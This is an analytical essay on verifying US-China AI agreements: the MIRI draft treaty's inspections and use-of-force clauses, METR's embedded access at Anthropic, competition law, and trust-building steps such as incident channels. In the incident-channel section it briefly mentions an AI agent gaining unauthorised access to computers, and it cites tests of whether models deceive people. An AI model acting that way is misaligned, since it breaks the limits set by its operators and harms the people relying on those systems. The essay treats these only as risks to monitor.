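The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 after another chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In May 2026, more than a year after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power, OPCW inspectors confirmed that his government had hidden dozens of chemical munitions. A challenge inspection could have found them only if someone had known where to look.

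Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network that would monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no one would need to make an accusation. This would help a government that had evidence but feared a diplomatic quarrel, though it would do less to reveal an undeclared site.

Automatic triggers would also need a very low rate of false alarms. At the 1 percent rate assumed earlier for a building's power meter, 100 data centres would produce more than 100,000 false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a simple check, and to an inspection only if the check does not explain the alarm.

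### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which can act only if both agree. The Council appoints the head of a technical body that runs the monitoring, and either country can veto that body's decisions. The head can change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

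A state that suspects a violation first asks the other state to explain. The accused state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until inspectors get in, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

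Inspectors would pass on only what was relevant to the agreement, but the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received. Each country could then judge for itself, though this would sacrifice the confidentiality that is one of the main reasons for having an international body.

A more serious weakness is that the Council must agree unanimously to approve an inspection, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty a visit goes ahead unless a large majority at the OPCW votes to block it. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The same rule appears to cover findings of violation and the penalties, which include extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and calls for sanctions. Negotiators could fix this by letting an inspection go ahead unless both countries objected. Until then, the two governments would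 have to rely on their permanent inspectors at declared sites and on their own intelligence.

### Force and withdrawal

The MIRI draft lets a country use force without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that another country is building, or about to build, superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build one.

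The attacker must act proportionately, try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, and say publicly what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a permitted attack or treat it as aggression, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force anyway if they thought a rival was about to build something that could kill everyone. Written rules would make the threat clearer and might limit its misuse. This is a reasonable argument for limits, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear-armed state would keep a promise not to retaliate after its data centre was bombed. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft invokes Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a training run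 is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

The precedents the draft cites, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, are also discouraging. After the bombing, inspectors lost access to Iraq for almost four years and to Iran's bombed enrichment plants for at least eighteen months. An attack might destroy one cluster of chips but leave the attacker much less able to find the next.

To leave the agreement, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, which required only three months' notice, but a government that had decided to build a forbidden model would hardly give up its chips and equipment first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options,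 such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but either country could also use these switches as a weapon in any other dispute.

Some objections apply to the whole treaty. The draft starts from the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book defends this claim much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best response and that governments must adopt one now. On the second point, Scher and colleagues reply that delay would leave more chips to track and more time to build secret data centres. They also accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor researchers and computing, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few people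 would be a greater threat to freedom.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting such evaluators, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

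The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, goes further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

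METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. The non-profit SecureBio, in the lowest, checks narrower questions about biological and chemical risks and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. By mid-October OpenAI had promised a similar system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but only Anthropic's was operating.

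METR has published unwelcome findings before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's earlier reviews relied heavily on what the company chose to provide, including internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Employee-like access lets METR look for information Anthropic has not selected. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it still depends on companies for access.

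In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security executive objected that six people cannot audit a whole frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but he noted that big banks get whole teams. The comparison is also weak because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give orders, while METR reports to the public. The reported terms cover access and publication but include no power to stop a training run.

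These evaluators are checking safety practices, not a cap on computation. To check a cap, they might need some of what Anthropic keeps from them. A common way to estimate training computation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in the training data

Training a model that uses a trillion weights for each token on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. An evaluator who could not see the architecture might not know the number of weights, and would then have to work from records of chip time.

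In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported the results of their own safety tests on each other's public models (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially when users tried to misuse them. So rival companies can cooperate and still criticise each other, but tests of finished models are little help in working out how much computation went into them.

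### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Two competitors that agree to slow down might break competition law, although a company that slows down by itself does not. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. European Union law specifically covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

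Safety may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an American engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, saying that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. AI companies could argue that a short, inspected pause differs from a permanent ban on price competition, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

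Hiring the same evaluator or agreeing on a common safety test is much easier to defend than agreeing on how much to train. But exchanging detailed training plans could help companies collude. An evaluator could reduce this risk by telling competitors only whether each company had passed.

The safest solution is for a government to impose the limit by law. American companies may lobby for this together without breaking competition law. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence under competition law for some voluntary agreements made under government supervision, though a president would have to decide that a training pause qualified. Neither route would bind a Chinese company, so the limit would still need an agreement between governments.

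### Handling an ambiguous finding

Suppose a power meter at a declared data centre records several hours of power use that looks like training, and the owner says the chips were doing inference. The owner should first have a chance to explain, because a premature accusation could start a crisis. It should also preserve its logs and pause the disputed job.

The pause matters because clarification takes time. The MIRI draft allows five days for an answer and one for access, a total of six even if the Council decides immediately. By then, a forbidden run that takes 13 days would be almost half complete. Pausing should do little harm to an innocent owner, since it can save the partly trained model and resume later. If 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion and last five years, they lose about $10 million in value over six idle days. The accuser could agree to pay this if the alarm proved false.

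Inspectors would meanwhile repeat the measurement. If it took three suspicious readings in a row to raise an alarm, the 100 data centres would produce about ten false alarms a year instead of more than 100,000, provided the errors were independent. Errors often would not be independent, so the next check should use a different method, such as re-execution.

A dispute commission could then examine whatever remained unclear, as the INF Treaty's commission did when the two sides argued over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. According to Trapp, technical evidence is useful in such a dispute only if it bears directly on the legal question, comes from accepted methods with known margins of error, and meets criteria the parties already share. For a training cap, the commission could report how many chips ran, for how long, and the likely range of FLOP. The governments would then decide whether this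 was a violation.

Separating fact-finding from judgment does not help if a powerful member rejects the findings. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, and the OPCW's Executive Council could not agree on a response.

If the commission finds a violation, a mild response may be enough for a state that still wants to comply. When the United States and Russia were going to miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, the OPCW's members required a completion schedule, regular reports and visits. They did not change the treaty or impose sanctions. Both countries eventually destroyed their declared stocks.

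Syria received a harsher response. After OPCW investigators blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine, Syria missed a 90-day deadline to declare the weapons used. OPCW members suspended its voting rights in April 2021 until it made a full declaration, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. Assad's government never made one, but the suspension had ended by October 2026, when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the return of Syria's rights under its new government.

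An AI agreement could use similar steps. A late declaration might lead to extra visits, and an unexplained job to tighter monitoring of the site where it ran. If a forbidden run were proven, the violator might have to shut down some of its chips, or the other side might be allowed an equal amount of extra training. Extra training would restore the balance but would also produce a second dangerous model.

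Late penalties are also less effective for AI than for chemical weapons. Inspectors can watch a state destroy a chemical shell, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Pausing a suspicious run early, while the evidence is still ambiguous, is therefore much better than punishing the violator after the model exists.

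## Whether inspection could build trust between today's AI rivals

The owner of a suspicious training run has to trust the other side before pausing it, because the other side must let the run resume if the evidence clears it. Supporters of inspection often argue that inspections themselves build trust, but inspectors can create one kind of trust without creating the others.

### Three kinds of trust

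A government may trust a measurement. The American officers at Votkinsk could rely on an X-ray machine to tell two missiles apart even if they thought every Soviet official was lying. It may also trust its rival's intentions and expect the rival to keep the agreement even where nobody can check. Or it may be willing to accept a stricter limit or open more of its own sites.

A government can check a rival's compliance without trusting its intentions or agreeing with it on lower limits. In 2019 the United States could still check warhead counts at Russian bases, but it trusted Russia's intentions much less than when New START began, and the two governments never agreed on lower limits.

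The argument for starting small is that rivals can first agree to something modest that they can check without exposing much. If the checks work, each side comes to trust the measurements. If the measurements then show compliance, each side starts to believe that the other means to comply, and both feel safe enough to take a larger step.

Trust in a measurement is the easiest part to create, because governments can test it. The host of a test site could train a model on some days and run only inference on others, while visitors with a power meter try to say which is which. If they detect all 20 hidden training runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the meter misses fewer than about 14 percent of such runs. A meter that missed 14 percent would get all 20 right only about one time in twenty:

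0.86²⁰ ≈ 5 percent

After 100 detections in a row, the figure falls to 3 percent. But the trial tests only the disguises the host was willing to use, and a government planning to cheat would keep its best one secret. Each side should therefore also make its own attempts to fool the meter.

Compliance with an easy step reveals much less about intentions, since even a government that plans to cheat later may see no point in cheating now. Take an official who thinks the rival is equally likely to be sincere or planning a later violation. If a sincere government would carry out the first step 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 90 percent, success barely changes the official's estimate that the rival is sincere:

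0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

If the step were so demanding that an insincere government would take it only 30 percent of the time, the estimated chance that the government is sincere would rise to 76 percent. The most informative steps are therefore those that would require a cheat to give something up, such as letting inspectors into a data centre it might want to use. These steps are also the hardest to agree on at the start.

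Even a government that believes its rival is sincere will make a further agreement only if that agreement leaves it better off. The American and Chinese armed forces have held talks on safety at sea since 1998. At their November 2026 meeting in Shanghai, they reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such talks may well prevent collisions, but they have not led to limits on either navy, and China cancelled them in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union did follow their treaty on intermediate-range missiles with one on long-range missiles, but both wanted the second treaty.

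The argument for small steps is therefore weakest on intentions. That may not matter much, because verification is meant to reduce the need to trust a rival's intentions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification could let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other.

### Where the two governments stand

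In a letter published on 28 July, AI company employees asked for tools rather than an immediate pause, according to Amodo. In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could start to create that time at their September meeting.

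President Trump rejected a slowdown. AP reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Inspectors could help with Vance's objection by checking whether China had paused, but not with Trump's, because the United States would still lose some of its lead in a verified pause.

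Trump's position in November was less clear. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he told Fox News that they both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on reasonable rules, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A headline that day in Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that he refused worldwide regulation. He could hold both views if he prefers an understanding with China to a global system, but neither commits him to limiting training.

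Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but he was not calling for a slowdown. Chinese officials also have an obvious reason to suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to contain China, since they come from companies that are ahead while the US government is tightening its limits on the chips China can use.

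The official dialogue between the US and China has more modest aims than inspection. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

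The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected that wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but its own announcement kept the usual term. This difference does little harm, but the channel would be much less useful if the two countries defined an incident differently.

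The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November and prepared for it through their existing trade talks, according to United Daily News. Bessent said beforehand that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In a post that appeared on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian hoped for a shared way to grade risks, rules on which incidents to report and how soon, and a larger role for other countries. None of these aims involves limits on training or visits by inspectors.

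The Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans in charge of military decisions has a similar gap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Proposals for a beginning

Incident reports are the smallest step, and the US and Chinese governments have already agreed to a channel for them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need rules that oblige its own developers to tell it when something goes badly wrong. The two sides would then have to settle how grave an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. One likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan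 of the Brookings Institution suggested focusing on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

An incident report is a declaration, so it can be false or incomplete. A government can check a report about a hospital on its own territory, but not one about a laboratory in the rival's. It could still estimate how much the rival leaves out. Suppose American intelligence independently knows of 10 incidents in China, and China's 40 reports include 8 of them. If the 10 are typical, China reports about 80 percent of its incidents, and the total is about:

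40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

The 10 incidents are unlikely to be typical, because spies tend to hear of the largest ones, and those are also the hardest for China to leave out. The true share reported is probably lower. But a government that reports embarrassing incidents when it can't tell whether its rival already knows about them gives better evidence of good intentions than one that passes an easy inspection.

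Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese, American and other researchers, look beyond incident reports in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November. They examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, an uncheckable promise to train models responsibly could be replaced with a claim that a site used less than 10²⁵ FLOP for training in March, which inspectors could check.

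The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Methods that other researchers have proposed fit these categories fairly well. Audits and staff interviews are oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs, and perhaps re-execution, provide proof about the computation. Power meters, network taps and functions inside chips are infrastructure.

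Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. They also discuss how to do that research so that both countries trust the results. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a list of methods worth testing, although it is not an official proposal.

Joint research would give each side more reason to trust the equipment, because its own engineers would have looked for flaws. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verification is one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Harack and colleagues expect early research to lower the cost of a future agreement and the security fears around it. But engineers who know how a device fails also know how to defeat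 it, so each side would have to assume that the other had learned the same weaknesses.

The first trials could use an old model, or one whose weights are already public, so that a leak would do little harm. They could take place at a closed test site with no customers and no connection to a working data centre. But a meter that works on an old model and a few hundred chips may fail on a frontier run, so engineers would have to repeat the tests on newer chips and larger clusters.

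Some of this work could begin without the governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work and shares limited information about new threats and how to detect dangerous abilities. Some of these exchanges would take place in official talks, and the less sensitive ones in unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II dialogues. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, so China might gain more from technical exchanges at first.

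Two writers in China's policy debate want rules on what developers must do before they release a model. Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that these rules should be the dialogue's next topic. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calls for rigorous tests of whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. Dong also recommends tamper-resistant records of which model ran and what it did. The two governments could compare such rules without sending inspectors. But a rule that applied only at release would miss a model that a company kept for its own research, and a rival might fear that model most.

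The War on the Rocks essay mentioned earlier considers a much larger step, in which each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size and carry it out only under monitoring. This would limit surprise without limiting the size of the run. With 30 days' notice of a run that took 29 days, a rival would have almost two months to prepare before the new model existed. The governments could begin with a very high threshold and lower it as their instruments improved.

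Baker favours starting with a limited system and wants governments to create the legal powers and precedents early, so that they can close the remaining gaps quickly once leaders want a stronger agreement. After a serious AI accident, for example, they could add inspectors to an existing system instead of negotiating one during a crisis.

### Objections from the sceptics

**Chip export controls.** The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and American negotiators kept those controls out of the September talks, although China had consistently wanted to reopen the subject. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according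 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Governments or companies could put all of these methods in place within about a year, and the paper suggests that they could also help monitor future agreements. The methods may well work for that purpose, but China has little reason to welcome a check that American officials designed to keep chips away from it. It would probably want equal control over the checks, or fewer restrictions in return. Washington would have to be willing to offer such a bargain before inspectors could confirm that both sides had kept it.

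The United States probably has about eight times as much AI computing power as China. At the speeds and 2025 chip counts used earlier, American chips could in principle complete about 2,000 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and Chinese chips about 250. A cap at that level would stop the United States from using its advantage to train a much larger model, but would leave it with far more chips than China for experiments and inference. Each side could complain that the cap favoured the other.

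On his way home from Shenzhen, Trump described a similar problem with nuclear weapons. He said Xi shared his interest in limits, but that it was very hard for someone with 4,000 weapons to offer to give up half. Negotiators can set unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of America's. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it, and renounced the treaty in 1934. Inequality is less of an obstacle to incident reports or joint trials, which don't require either country to give up chips.

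**The value of a short lead.** The War on the Rocks proposal assumes that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Say that getting caught with a secret run costs a government 100, and that an undetected run brings a two-month lead worth 10. Inspectors then need only about a 9 percent chance of catching the run to make cheating unprofitable:

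10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9 percent

If the same lead were decisive and worth 1,000, they would need about a 91 percent chance. No one has shown that an AI verification system can reach that level against a determined state.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody benefits from winning a race to build superintelligence that people cannot control. A government that accepted this would have no reason to cheat. But no inspection of a data centre can settle whether people could control superintelligence, and a government that thinks it could would still see a great benefit in winning the race.

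Fear of espionage is the objection with the best technical answer, which is private checking of the kind that sealed computers and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, and Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both point to such methods. This agreement between writers in both countries is encouraging, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a system on a frontier training run.

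Some of the information that companies guard would be more valuable to a rival than the rest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by IFP researchers, argues that American and Chinese companies probably already understand most general measures of AI progress, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. This is a good reason to start with those measures, but it does not apply to training code or the layout of a secure site.

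Technical solutions could also be ready before governments are willing to use them. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block an agreement before technical limits do. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

**Technology that changes faster than treaties.** When American and Chinese leaders first promised talks on AI risk in 2023, another article in Lawfare warned that diplomats would have to work quickly because frontier research was moving so fast. If the rivals took five steps and needed six months for each, they would finish in two and a half years. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, the computation needed for a given ability would fall over that time by a factor of:

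3^2.5 ≈ 16

A cap designed for the start of the process could be nearly useless by the end. The governments could save time by preparing several steps at once, for example by testing meters while they negotiate rules for declarations. They could also let a technical body adjust the limits, as the MIRI draft does. Neither solution would help if one side made a decisive advance between two steps.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts the governments will get that far. He told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks. Further progress may depend on events outside the talks. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027,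 and a collapse in trade relations could also end the AI dialogue, since the same officials run both.
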